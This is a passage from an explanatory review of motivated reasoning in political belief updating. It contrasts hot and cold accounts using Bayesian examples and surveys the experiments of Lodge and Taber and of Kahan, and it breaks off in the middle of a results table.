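# Motivated reasoning in political belief updating: hot and cold accounts, and the evidence on biased updating

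## What it means to update a political belief with bias

Motivated reasoning is reasoning skewed by a desire to reach a particular conclusion. In politics, researchers study it mainly through belief updating, which is how much citizens change their view of the facts in response to new information, and whether they change it as much for unwelcome news as for welcome news. Partisans often disagree about plain facts, and researchers dispute why. "Hot" accounts attribute the disagreement to feeling and group loyalty. According to "cold" accounts, people who start from different beliefs and trust different sources would disagree even if none of them preferred a particular answer.

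A poll from October 2012, a month before a US presidential election, gives a concrete case. Pollsters at the University of Massachusetts were asking registered voters in the state whether unemployment had risen or fallen over the past year. Halfway through, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that the rate had dropped to 7.8%, which was 1.2 points lower than a year earlier and the lowest since Barack Obama took office. Before the announcement 25% of respondents said, correctly, that unemployment had fallen; afterwards 38% did, the pollsters wrote in HuffPost. Among liberals the share rose by 27 points, among conservatives by 9. Conservatives interviewed right after the news had in fact moved too, but within a day or two conservative answers were back about where they had started. (Different people answered on different days, so the poll compares groups and does not follow anyone's change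 of mind.)

At the time, some Republicans were suggesting that the administration had falsified the numbers. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, tweeted that "these Chicago guys" had changed them. Sood and Khanna, who recount the episode, say it is unclear whether Welch believed that.

The conservatives may have found good news for Obama unpleasant and used the accusation to dismiss it. Or they may have heard from people they trusted that the figure was false and given it less weight, as anyone would. Schaffner and Roche (2017), in *Misinformation and Motivated Reasoning*, studied reactions to the same announcement and concluded that motivated reasoning was the better explanation, partly because of how long people took to answer. Republicans were slower on the unemployment question, and more than a third of them put the rate between 10 and 15%, according to *In Defense of Alternative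 Facts*, a summary in the sociology magazine Contexts. Schaffner and Roche suggest that Republicans were slower because it takes effort to deal with a fact that does not fit. They may be right, but people who had heard conflicting accounts of the number and were unsure which to believe would also be slow.

The cold reading requires partisans to differ in how much they trust official figures. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2026), in *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them*, describe a survey in which 60% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had little or no trust in federal information about crime. Republican mistrust of government information rose under Joe Biden and fell after Donald Trump returned to office, while Democratic mistrust did the reverse. But when the polling firm SSRS (2026) asked about federal statistics such as the unemployment rate, 53% of Republicans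 and 50% of Democrats tended to trust them, a difference within the margin of error. The partisan gap in trust may therefore be much smaller for jobs figures than for government information in general. Trust that changes with the party in the White House is also consistent with both readings, since partisans may be responding to a change in who runs the agencies, or their motives may already be biasing how much they trust the source.

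### Bayes' rule and the size of a fair update

To call an update biased, one needs a picture of an unbiased one. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that tells a person how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

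The prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they assign to it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it serves as the weight of the evidence.

Suppose a weak jobs report is half as probable if the economy has improved over the past year as if it has not. The likelihood ratio is then 1/2. Someone who starts out 80% confident that the economy has improved has odds of 4:1. Halving those odds gives 2:1, so their confidence should fall to 67%.

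Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, so the shift in log odds measures the strength of the evidence. In base 2, odds of 4:1 are +2 and this report is worth −1. On this scale, giving the report half weight means moving by −½, to +1½, which is a probability of 74%.

| | Before | Log odds before | Shift | Log odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
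| Believer, full weight | 80% | +2 | −1 | +1 | 67% |
| Believer, half weight | 80% | +2 | −½ | +1½ | 74% |
| Doubter, full weight | 20% | −2 | −1 | −3 | 11% |

The doubter and the full-weight believer treat the report identically, but the doubter drops 9 percentage points and the believer drops 13. A researcher who compared raw percentage points would wrongly conclude that the believer was more open-minded. A widening gap between two people can also mislead. The half-weight believer and the doubter begin 60 points apart and end 63 apart, although both move toward the evidence.

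People who give evidence half its proper weight are not necessarily engaged in motivated reasoning, because some may underweight all evidence, welcome or not. This habit is called conservatism (in a sense unrelated to politics), and *The Fake News Effect* (2020) lists it among the departures from Bayes' rule that an experimenter has to distinguish from motivated reasoning. The telltale sign of motivated reasoning is asymmetric updating, in which a person's beliefs move further in response to congenial information than to equally strong uncongenial information.

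Outside a laboratory, it is hard to judge whether two pieces of evidence are of equal weight, because Bayes' rule takes the likelihood ratio as given. The US jobs report of December 4, 2026 showed unemployment falling to 4.0% while employers shed 6,000 jobs, against forecasts of a gain of around 90,000. Rosenberg (2026) collected reactions in *Shockingly Weak Jobs Report Shows Growth Stalled in November*. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because an economy near full employment cannot add many jobs. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak", citing thin hiring and wages that trailed inflation. Neither was speaking for a party; they interpreted the same numbers differently because they had different models of the economy. The Democratic congressman Steny Hoyer also saw a setback. He had a political reason to see one,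 but his reading was much the same as Long's, so we cannot tell from his words alone how he reached it.

### Two motives, and a limit on one of them

The field takes its basic terms from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which distinguishes an accuracy motive, the desire to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from a directional motive, the desire to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that both motives act through ordinary thinking, by influencing which memories, rules and strategies people use. An accuracy motive leads people to use those that seem most appropriate, while a directional motive leads them to use those most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

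Much of the evidence Kunda reviewed on the motive to be accurate came from experiments in which researchers told some participants they would have to justify their judgments to others. Those participants relied less on first impressions, but only if they were warned before they received the information. A warning given afterwards, though still before the judgment, made no difference, which suggests that the motive affects how people take information in. Wanting to be right does not always help, however. In one experiment, the participants who expected to justify themselves let irrelevant details sway their predictions more than the others did.

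Directional motives do not let people believe whatever they like, though later popular versions of the idea tend to omit this limit. On Kunda's account, people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough evidence for it. A student who hopes to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures without noticing the selection, and so keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity". People often give up the conclusion they wanted when the arguments against it are strong.

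The 2012 poll fits this limit rather well, because conservatives' answers moved when the figure was fresh, then moved back as a reason to doubt it began to circulate. But the poll also fits the cold account, since an accusation from a trusted source is also information.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) points out that someone may badly want both to be right and to reach a certain answer. Most researchers use the term "motivated reasoning" only when the second motive, the directional one, dominates.

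### Where "hot" and "cold" come from

The temperature metaphor is older than Kunda's paper. Zajonc, in *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), credits "hot cognition" to Robert Abelson, a Yale psychologist who published a chapter titled "Computer Simulation of 'Hot' Cognition" in 1963. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *In Memoriam*, Abelson's modeling brought out the importance of feeling when psychology was increasingly focused on cognition. In 1965, Abelson and John Carroll simulated a political true believer. Zajonc illustrates the distinction with "I like Joe", a hot cognition, and "Joe is a boy", a cold one.

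"Hot cognition" has two meanings. For Abelson and Zajonc, it is thinking influenced by feeling, as when the thought of a politician brings up liking or disgust that affects what the person thinks next. In what Kunda calls the "hot versus cold cognition controversy", it is thinking influenced by a wish about the conclusion. Feelings and wishes usually go together in politics, but a frightened voter may believe the very thing they least want to be true. Cold cognition explains thinking by beliefs, memory, attention and inference alone.

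The controversy dates from the 1970s, when critics argued that every experiment said to show motivated reasoning also had a cold explanation. On this account, people drew flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions plausible. Some theorists decided that no experiment of the usual kind could show which explanation was right. Hutmacher and colleagues still consider this an open problem in the field.

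### Four findings that go by the name of bias

"Bias" covers several different measurements. Hutmacher and colleagues note that researchers have treated ratings of an argument's strength, judgments of a source's credibility and the polarization of beliefs all as indicators of motivated reasoning. It helps to distinguish four patterns and ask whether a Bayesian with no motive could show each one.

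The mildest is the prior attitude effect, the tendency to rate arguments on one's own side as stronger. This doesn't prove that people update unequally, because Bayesians with different priors can rate a source differently and still update equally on what it reports. Suppose a source is either good, and right nine times in ten, or worthless, and right half the time, with even chances of each. It reports that some claim is false. Someone who was 80% confident in the claim lowers the chance that the source is good from 50% to 34%, while someone who was 20% confident raises it to 60%. A survey would show a clear gap in their ratings of the source, but both update their odds on the claim by the same likelihood ratio, 3/7, because the report had a 30% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false. The believer's confidence in the claim falls to 63% and the doubter's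 to 10%.

The believer would go wrong by using the prior twice, first to mark the source down for disagreeing and then to discount the same report because its source now looks poor, and would stop near 70%. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* describes weighting evidence by its fit with existing beliefs as confirmation bias. It grants that this might be consistent with Bayes' rule, which only involves multiplying prior odds by the weight of the evidence, but adds that anyone who wants accurate beliefs should base that weight on something other than what they already believe.

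Updating less on uncongenial evidence is a separate finding, which Bayesian reasoning can explain only if the person already holds a particular view of the source. Someone who already thinks that a statistics agency flatters the president will give its good numbers little weight and its bad numbers a great deal. If that person also opposes the president, the result looks just like motivated reasoning. This explanation fails when everyone knows how reliable the evidence is and it is equally reliable in both directions. Hutmacher and colleagues report that some psychologists suspect motives bias how people select and evaluate information, but not the updating that follows.

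Attitude polarization is the stronger claim that two sides see the same evidence and each becomes more extreme in its own direction. Two Bayesians who agree on the likelihood ratio cannot polarize this way, however far apart they start, because the evidence moves both in the same direction. Bayesians can polarize if their other beliefs lead them to disagree about which side the evidence supports.

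Backfire occurs within one person, when their belief moves away from the evidence. Even a Bayesian could do this if they distrusted the source enough. For example, a voter convinced that officials fake the figures when things are bad might take a very good number just before an election as a sign of trouble. In the 2012 poll, the conservatives' answers returned to roughly where they had been, which is a failure to hold on to an update rather than backfire. The two groups grew apart because the liberals moved.

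### Beliefs about facts and attitudes toward politicians

All of this applies most directly to factual beliefs, such as whether unemployment fell. An attitude is an evaluation of a policy or a politician, so it has no true value that a voter could move toward. A voter who cares more about abortion or a war can accept that unemployment fell and still disapprove of the president without making an error.

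Studies of factual beliefs and studies of political judgments can therefore reach different results. Lebo and Cassino (2007), in *The Aggregated Consequences of Motivated Reasoning*, found that unemployment and inflation barely affected approval of the president among the president's own partisans, while other citizens did adjust their approval. The pattern held under presidents of both parties. In the 2012 poll, by contrast, the president's opponents barely changed their answers. These findings are compatible because one study tracked how people judged a president and the other tracked what they thought had happened to a number. Loyal partisans may know the unemployment rate and still not hold it against their side. Some experimenters now ask about each separately, for example whether a policy works and whether the respondent supports it. Writers use the older term "attitude polarization"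 for both, which obscures the difference.

Researchers are divided among three positions. Milton Lodge and Charles Taber, political scientists at Stony Brook University, argue that feelings about political objects arise automatically, before deliberation, and steer the reasoning that follows. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people accept or dismiss evidence to keep their standing in the groups they belong to. Defenders of the Bayesian view argue that voters in different parties learn from events and move in much the same direction, and that differences in priors and in trust in sources can explain much of the remaining disagreement.

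## Lodge and Taber's case that feeling steers political reasoning

Lodge and Taber's theory is mainly about the order of mental events. Erisen, Lodge and Taber (2014) set out the steps most clearly in *Affective Contagion in Effortful Political Thinking*.

Lodge and Taber picture memory as a network in which ideas are connected to one another and to good or bad feelings. When someone reads the word "Obama", the idea of Obama becomes active, and whatever feeling the person has attached to him follows within about 200 milliseconds. That feeling can set a goal for the thinking that follows, and on this account that is the source of directional motives. Activity also spreads to neighboring ideas (Democrat, president), and it spreads more readily to ideas that share the feeling already aroused. Someone who dislikes Obama will therefore tend to think first of things to hold against him. Erisen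 and colleagues call this affective contagion. The whole process takes less than a second and happens outside awareness. If a pollster then asks for an opinion, the person builds one from the considerations that have come to mind, and believes those considerations were the reason for it.

The stored feeling is a running total, which Lodge and his colleagues call an "on-line" tally because people update it as information arrives. A voter who hears that a candidate backed a good bill might add two points, then subtract three on hearing of a broken promise. Months later, the voter may have forgotten both facts but still know that they slightly dislike the candidate. Lodge and Taber (2005), in *The Automaticity of Affect for Political Leaders, Groups, and Issues*, regard this as partly good news for democracy, because people who do badly on tests of political knowledge may still retain a summary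 of most of what they have heard.

A tally like this is unbiased as long as each new item counts the same whatever the current total is. It becomes biased if the voter takes three points off a disliked candidate for a broken promise but only one point off a favorite. To show that this happens, researchers have to show both that feelings arrive early and that they alter the thinking that follows.

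### How quickly the feeling arrives

To test the timing, Lodge and Taber borrowed a method from the psychologist Russell Fazio. A participant sees one word, the prime, for a fifth of a second, then another word, the target. The participant presses a button as fast as possible to classify the target's meaning as good or bad, and is not asked about the prime. If the prime is "cockroach", most people should be quick to classify "disgusting" as bad and slow to classify "delightful" as good, because the prime has already aroused dislike.

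Lodge and Taber ran three experiments on Stony Brook undergraduates, using political primes instead of ones like "cockroach". The experiments had 80, 162 and 95 participants. The primes included people (Gore, Lincoln, Hitler), groups (Democrats, Republicans, politicians) and issues (taxes, peace). The third experiment used an expanded list of 30 primes, which included welfare, the National Rifle Association (NRA) and candidates for mayor of New York. Participants rated the primes afterwards, so pairs could be classified by each student's own feelings. For example, "Republicans" followed by "rainbow" was a match for a student who liked Republicans and a mismatch for one who did not.

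The target appeared either 300 milliseconds or one second after the prime appeared. Earlier research had found that conscious expectations take about 500 milliseconds to form, so an effect at the short delay would be too early to be deliberate. By the long delay, any automatic activation should have faded.

In all three experiments, students responded faster to matching pairs than to mismatching ones at the short delay, with no significant difference at the long delay. The differences were only hundredths of a second, with average response times between roughly 0.55 and 0.73 seconds, but the contrast between the two delays was statistically significant each time (p < .001).

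The first experiment allowed a cold explanation. Its targets were adjectives such as "magnificent" and "repulsive", and a student might have believed that Rudy Giuliani had done something magnificent. Lodge and Taber therefore used targets with no sensible connection to politics, such as "rainbow" and "toothache", in the other two experiments, and the effect persisted. Beliefs alone can hardly explain why the name of a disliked politician would help someone classify "toothache" as bad.

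The effect appeared when primes aroused strong, one-sided feelings in the student, but not when those feelings were weak or mixed, and in a few comparisons the pattern reversed. Political knowledge mattered less consistently than strength of attitude. In the second experiment, students above and below the median on a knowledge test both showed the effect, whereas in the third only the more knowledgeable half did. Lodge and Taber suggest this is because the second experiment mostly used names on which every New Yorker had an opinion after the 2000 election. Results were weakest for issues, for which the overall test in the third experiment fell short of significance (p = .137). These findings fit a theory about well-formed attitudes, but not Lodge and Taber's broader claim that every political concept a person has ever evaluated brings a feeling "automatically and inescapably to mind".

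Two related pieces of evidence are weaker. In *Activation of Political Attitudes*, Morris, Squires and colleagues (2003) measured the N400, a dip in voltage at the scalp about 400 milliseconds after a word that does not fit its context, such as "dog" in "I like my coffee with cream and dog". They recorded 14 graduate students and dropped three who blinked too much. The primes were chosen for each student from 37 political terms: the five the student had been quickest to call positive and the five quickest to be called negative. The targets were personality adjectives such as "honest" and "cruel". The dip averaged 2.36 microvolts after mismatching pairs and 0.63 after matching ones. The difference was significant (p < .05), but it rests on 11 people and their strongest attitudes. Using personality adjectives also leaves the cold explanation open. A student who believes a politician is dishonest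 might find "honest" a poor fit in meaning, and the N400 is best known as a response to that kind of poor fit.

Morris and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students read a brochure about an invented congressman, William Lucas. The students took between 1.1 and 2.1 seconds to verify facts about him, such as whether he was a Democrat, but an average of 0.69 seconds to classify an emotional word after seeing his name. Lodge and Taber interpreted this as evidence that feelings come to mind faster than facts. But the two tasks are not comparable, because anyone can tell that "delightful" is a good word without recalling how they feel about Lucas.

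It is also uncertain what a matching prime speeds up. Lodge and Taber discuss, and are sympathetic to, the possibility that a disliked name prepares a person to avoid something, so that the "bad" response is already partly under way when the target appears. In that case, the experiment would show a real feeling affecting a button press, not a judgment about politics.

### Cartoon faces and the thoughts that follow

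Erisen and colleagues then tested whether an early feeling changes what people think of next. In their first experiment, 224 Stony Brook students each saw a simple cartoon face for 39 milliseconds, between two masking images that kept it out of awareness. A statement then appeared, predicting that the number of illegal immigrants coming to the United States would rise drastically, and the student typed one thought about it. This happened up to ten times, and then up to ten more times with a statement about the country's energy needs. Each student was randomly assigned to see only smiling faces, only frowning faces or only neutral faces with no mouth. When asked afterwards, none reported noticing the faces.

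| Average number of thoughts listed | Frowning face | Neutral face | Smiling face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, negative | 2.53 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| Immigration, positive | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| Energy, negative | 1.76 | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| Energy, positive | 0.61 | 1.30 | 1.67 |

The faces mattered more than the students' prior opinions. Erisen and colleagues measured both effects with Cohen's f, which compares differences between groups with variation within them; by convention, 0.1 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.4 large. On immigration, f was 0.31 for the faces and about 0.2 for prior attitudes. On energy, it was 0.36 for the faces and 0.12 for prior attitudes. Opponents of illegal immigration who saw smiling faces still listed more negative thoughts (1.63) than positive ones (1.29), so Erisen and colleagues are not quite right that students listed about twice as many thoughts matching the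 face as opposing it, whatever their prior attitude.

The second experiment tested whether the effect carried through to opinions. Another 125 students saw 42 faces each while listing thoughts about six immigration policies, and at least half an hour later they rated those policies on a scale from −3 to +3. The results matched the prediction for policies friendly to immigrants, such as allowing illegal immigrants already in the country to stay. Erisen and colleagues estimate that smiling faces, compared with frowning ones, raised support for these policies by 0.77 points through the thoughts they prompted. For restrictive policies, such as building more border fences, the thoughts prompted by smiling faces raised support by 1.13 points, but a separate effect of the faces lowered it by 1.10, so the total effect was close to zero. Erisen and colleagues did not measure mood, but they suspect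 that the smiles put students in a good mood, which made them less willing to punish anyone.

The cartoon-smile experiment is the best evidence in the program that feeling by itself affects political thinking. A cartoon smile contains no information about immigration, and the researchers chose at random who saw it, so neither different priors nor different trust in sources can explain the change in people's thoughts. The evidence that those thoughts then changed opinions is weaker, because the researchers did not assign the thoughts at random and other things may have influenced both. It is also surprising that a drawing shown for 39 milliseconds should outweigh a person's settled view of immigration. That result would be more convincing if a laboratory other than the one that proposed the theory replicated it.

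### Gun control and affirmative action

The best-known experiments use real political arguments. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) report two nearly identical studies, with 126 and 136 Stony Brook students. Each student chose what to read about either gun control or affirmative action and judged a fixed set of arguments about the other issue.

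In the first task, students saw a computer screen with 16 hidden arguments in rows labeled by source, and they could open eight. For gun control, the sources were the NRA, the Republican Party, the Democratic Party and Citizens Against Handguns, and Taber and Lodge made sure students knew which side each was on. In the second task, students rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers took these arguments from the publications of real parties and interest groups and edited them to be similar in length and complexity. On average, students rated all eight about equally strong. In both tasks, the researchers told students to be even-handed and to expect to explain the issue to other students.

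The table gives the size of the bias in each task. Attitudes and outcomes both run from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.40 means that the outcome is higher by 40% of its range for a policy's firmest supporters than for its firmest opponents. A value of 0 would mean no bias. For ratings, the outcome is how far a student favored the arguments for the policy over those against. For reading choices, it is the share of opened arguments that came from the policy's supporters.

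| | All students | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third | Weakest attitudes | Strongest attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings** | | | | | |
| Affirmative action, study 1 | 0.42 | −0.23 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Gun control, study 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Affirmative action, study 2 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gun control, study 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
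| **Reading choices** | | | | | |
| Affirmative action, study 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Gun control, study 1 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Affirmative action, study 2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Gun control, study 2 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The ratings show a substantial prior attitude effect in the sample as a whole, for both issues in both studies. The effect is usually larger among students who know more about politics or feel more strongly. But each third contains only about 20 students, and in the first gun control study the least knowledgeable were as biased as the most. The reading choices vary more consistently with knowledge. The most knowledgeable students took 70 to 75% of their arguments from their own side. Those who opposed stricter gun control opened, on average, six arguments from the NRA or the Republicans and two from the other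 side.

Taber and Lodge also secretly timed the students as they read and rated the arguments. Disconfirmation bias, their term for accepting congenial arguments at face value and looking for faults in uncongenial ones, should make people spend longer on the uncongenial ones. Across all students, the difference was only a second or two and just short of significance (p = .068). Among students with more knowledge or stronger attitudes, it was four to seven seconds, or 25 to 50% more time. Students with little knowledge and weak attitudes spent longer on arguments they agreed with.

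In the second study, students wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They mostly criticized the arguments that went against their views. They had fewer thoughts about the arguments that fit their views, and those were mostly supportive. More knowledgeable students wrote more and were more one-sided. A fair number of comments said only that the student liked or disliked the argument, although the researchers had asked students to set their feelings aside.

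To test for attitude polarization, Taber and Lodge fitted a line to predict students' attitudes after a task from their attitudes before it. A slope above 1 means that students ended further apart, on average, than they began. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments on affirmative action, the slope was 1.27, so two who began 50 points apart on a 100-point scale would typically finish 63 points apart. For those with the strongest attitudes, it was 1.30. Students with weak attitudes did not polarize, and, with one exception, neither did the least knowledgeable.

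These results are weaker than their reputation. Polarization was clear for affirmative action, but for gun control the slopes among knowledgeable and strongly opinionated students were significant only at a lenient 10% level, or not even then. Students who chose their own reading also saw different evidence. Someone who reads six arguments from the NRA and two from its opponents may update fairly on that lopsided sample and still become more hostile to gun control, in which case the bias would be in the choice of reading. Only the rating task, where everyone saw the same eight arguments, tests polarization in the strict sense, which later researchers have often failed to find.

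Taber and Lodge consider their most important result to be that students whose ratings or reading choices were most one-sided polarized, while the least one-sided students did not. They believe this connects biased processing directly to polarization. But the result is a correlation, because the researchers did not make anyone process information in a biased way, and the most one-sided students may have differed from the others in other ways.

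### From a fast feeling to a biased judgment

The experiments support the theory's claim that feelings come first better than its claim that those feelings steer later reasoning. The priming studies show that a political name can arouse a feeling before a person has time to deliberate. But a feeling that arises in 300 milliseconds might have no effect on how much weight the person gives a jobs report ten minutes later. Lodge and Taber allow that a later conscious assessment may overturn the first reaction, and they leave open when feelings lead to healthy skepticism and when they lead to bias.

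The 2006 experiments come closer to studying how people weigh evidence, but Taber and Lodge measured attitudes and how strongly people held them, and did not measure or vary feeling. Someone with a strong attitude to gun control has strong feelings about it, but very often also has firm beliefs about what guns do, a stock of arguments and a view on which organizations are honest. A cold account can use these to explain much of what the students did, without assuming that they wanted a particular conclusion. An argument that contradicts what a person firmly believes will look weak to them and take longer to read, because they need to check surprising claims. Knowledgeable people will also have more objections ready.

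The choice of reading is harder to explain away. The researchers had asked students to prepare to explain the controversy to others, and a student whose only motive was that task would have good reason to open the arguments they knew least well, presumably the other side's. Distrust of the other side might still account for some of the pattern, but a student who distrusts the NRA's conclusions still needs to know its arguments to explain them.

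Taber and Lodge take the cold reading seriously. They grant that one could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article, since a carefully formed attitude may deserve more trust than an opponent's slogan. But they find polarization and avoiding information "difficult to square with a normatively acceptable model". They also argue that experiments can show when people change their minds but not when they should. This is especially hard to judge for the policy arguments because none had a known likelihood ratio, so nobody could calculate how much a fair-minded student should have changed their mind.

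In a 2012 exchange about the article, Taber and Lodge responded to the suggestion that people cling to their beliefs because they are convinced the beliefs are accurate, and not because of feeling. They replied that the contrast is suspect, because confidence in a belief often comes from feelings and wishes. They may well be right. If so, a voter's priors are not purely cold, and the Bayesian explanation of disagreement assumes part of what it is meant to explain. But the reply also makes the theory harder to test, because a person's confidence in their beliefs can then count as evidence for either side.

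### Whether the laboratory exaggerates the effect

In the same exchange, the political scientist James Druckman accepted that the experiments were internally sound, but objected that they may substantially overstate how much motivated reasoning there is in politics, because people are sometimes motivated to be accurate. The design of the experiments gives his objection some support. Taber and Lodge thought that earlier researchers had failed to find polarization partly because the arguments in their studies were too dull to arouse partisan feeling, so Taber and Lodge took contentious material from interest groups. Choosing material likely to produce the bias is a reasonable way to test whether a mechanism exists, but a poor way to estimate how common it is.

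Taber and Lodge agreed that a strong motive to be accurate would probably reduce bias. But their students had been told to be fair and expected to explain the issue to others, and they doubted that everyday politics supplies a stronger motive than that. Groenendyk and Krupnikov's *What Motivates Reasoning* (2020) gives a reason to share this doubt. A person who misjudges a purchase bears the consequences, but voters decide collectively, so one citizen gains little by working out the right answer.

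Taber and Lodge's reply on incentives is therefore good, but it does not address the choice of issues and people. Many political questions are less heated than gun control, and many citizens resemble the students with weak attitudes, who showed little bias on most measures. Taber and Lodge make a similar point when they explain why political persuasion often works. They expect people to be most open to it when their feelings are weak and they know little, or when they do not notice the influence. They argue that their wider theory, which they have also turned into a computer simulation of a voter called John Q. Public, explains both stubbornness and persuasion. The bias may therefore be strong in a politically engaged minority and slight in much of the public, but we cannot estimate the size of each group from a sample of students in political science courses.

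### Measuring the body's response

Reaction times are an indirect measure of feeling. In *Hot Politics*, Bakker, Schumacher and Rooduijn (2021) measured bodily responses in 397 people recruited at a university laboratory and several public locations. Participants watched short videos of left-wing or right-wing rhetoric on prominent issues. The researchers gauged arousal by how well the skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweat. Facial sensors recorded activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, as a sign of negative feeling, and the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile, as a sign of positive feeling.

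The results support part of the theory. People with more extreme attitudes were more aroused, and uncongenial rhetoric produced signs of negative feeling. But congenial rhetoric produced no corresponding positive response, and people who knew more about politics were not significantly more aroused than others. The last finding fits poorly with the Stony Brook account, in which knowledgeable citizens are more biased partly because they have evaluated political ideas more often and so have stronger feelings about them. Perhaps knowledge increases bias mainly by supplying counterarguments, a mechanism Taber and Lodge also proposed.

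Bakker and colleagues also found that arousal predicted whether people changed their position on an issue, independently of the emotions they reported. This supports the theory more directly than a fast button press does, because it connects a bodily response to a change of opinion. But the researchers assigned people to videos, not to levels of arousal, and people may become aroused because they find an argument unexpectedly persuasive.

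## Kahan's case that people reason to protect their standing in a group

Dan Kahan starts from how a mistaken belief affects the person who holds it. Suppose a woman in a conservative town misjudges the risk of climate change. Her mistake has no effect on the climate, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to matter. But if she adopts the view her neighbors associate with the other party, she may lose their trust, and possibly work. So it is in her interest to believe what her group believes, whether or not it is true. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. In his view people hold these beliefs sincerely, because the pressure works unconsciously, by making evidence for the group's position seem stronger.

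Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, stress that few factual questions trigger identity-protective reasoning. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections, for example. A question triggers this reasoning only after rival answers have become signs of loyalty to rival groups, as has happened with climate change and gun control. When it does, choices that make sense for each person harm everyone, because the groups are slow to agree about real dangers. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons".

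Like Lodge and Taber, Kahan believes that directional motives distort political reasoning, but he disagrees about which kind of thinking is responsible. Kahan (2016) argues in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* that careful thinkers should be more biased, because they can find faults in unwelcome evidence that other people would miss. If the bias came from feelings that arise within a fraction of a second, one might instead expect slow, careful thought to correct it. He cites surveys in which the people who score highest on tests of reasoning are the most divided over climate change and gun control. Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students also tended to be the most biased.

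Kahan's experiments do not measure the social penalty his account depends on, since participants' neighbors do not see their answers to an anonymous online survey. Kahan argues that a survey on a charged topic triggers the same reactions and handling of evidence that protect people's standing in daily life, which is a plausible assumption.

### Where the motive enters Bayes' rule

*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan 2016) states the account as a claim about the likelihood ratio, the weight a person gives to new evidence. Kahan distinguishes three ways people set that weight.

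| | What sets the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Truth-seeking reasoning | The quality of the evidence, judged independently of prior beliefs and loyalties |
| Confirmation bias | The person's prior belief |
| Politically motivated reasoning | Whether accepting the evidence would bring the person's beliefs into line with their group's |

Confirmation bias and politically motivated reasoning are easy to confuse because a person's group usually influences their prior beliefs too. Someone who discounts evidence to stay in line with the group will seem to discount it because it contradicts what they already believe.

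To separate confirmation bias from reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group, a researcher can change what the evidence means for the group without changing people's prior beliefs. Kahan describes an experiment in which some participants read about geoengineering, technology that might counteract global warming without limits on carbon emissions, while others read about the need for stricter limits. Compared with the second group, participants who read about geoengineering rated evidence of global warming as stronger if they favored free markets and weaker if they were suspicious of them. Learning about a possible remedy gives nobody a reason to revise their belief about whether humans are warming the planet, so confirmation bias does not predict these shifts. They are some of the best evidence that Kahan's distinction is real.

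Kahan also cites experiments on nanotechnology, which few participants knew anything about. People with different cultural values disagreed more about its risks after reading about it. This evidence is less persuasive, because someone with no opinion on nanotechnology may still have firm beliefs about industry or new technologies in general.

Kahan thinks that measuring people's beliefs before and after they read something is not enough to detect this bias. He imagines Donny, a Democrat, and Rose, a Republican, who both put the odds that humans are the main cause of warming at 2:1. A researcher shows them a study with a likelihood ratio of 3. Donny moves to 6:1, or from 67% to 86%. Rose stays at 67% because she had already seen the study and taken it into account. Neither is biased, but Rose looks stubborn because her belief didn't change during the experiment.

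Kahan therefore recommends giving everyone the same evidence, varying at random whether it suits their group, and comparing the weight they give it. In one such experiment, participants watched a film of a protest. The researchers told some that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they supported gay rights. Viewers with opposing cultural values disagreed about what they had seen, such as whether the protesters had blocked or screamed at pedestrians, and their perceptions reversed when the supposed cause changed.

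In another experiment, researchers randomly described a highly qualified scientist to participants as seeing either a high or a low risk in something like global warming or nuclear waste. People were more willing to call the scientist an expert if the position was the usual one in their own cultural group. Kahan treats such ratings as a sign of the likelihood ratio people would assign. But a biased-looking rating does not prove a biased update, as the earlier example of the source of unknown quality showed. Critics also object that randomizing whether evidence is congenial does not randomize the motive, because uncongenial evidence usually conflicts with people's prior beliefs as well.

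### A test of open-mindedness

In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) used this design to test whether more reflective people are more biased. In July 2012, 1,750 American adults took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents for the ball, but the correct answer is 5 cents, which only 13% of participants worked out.

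Kahan told one randomly chosen group that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on the test, and another group that people who reject it do. A control group heard neither claim. Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of whether someone is reflective and open-minded.

| Average rating of the test | Left-leaning participants | Right-leaning participants |
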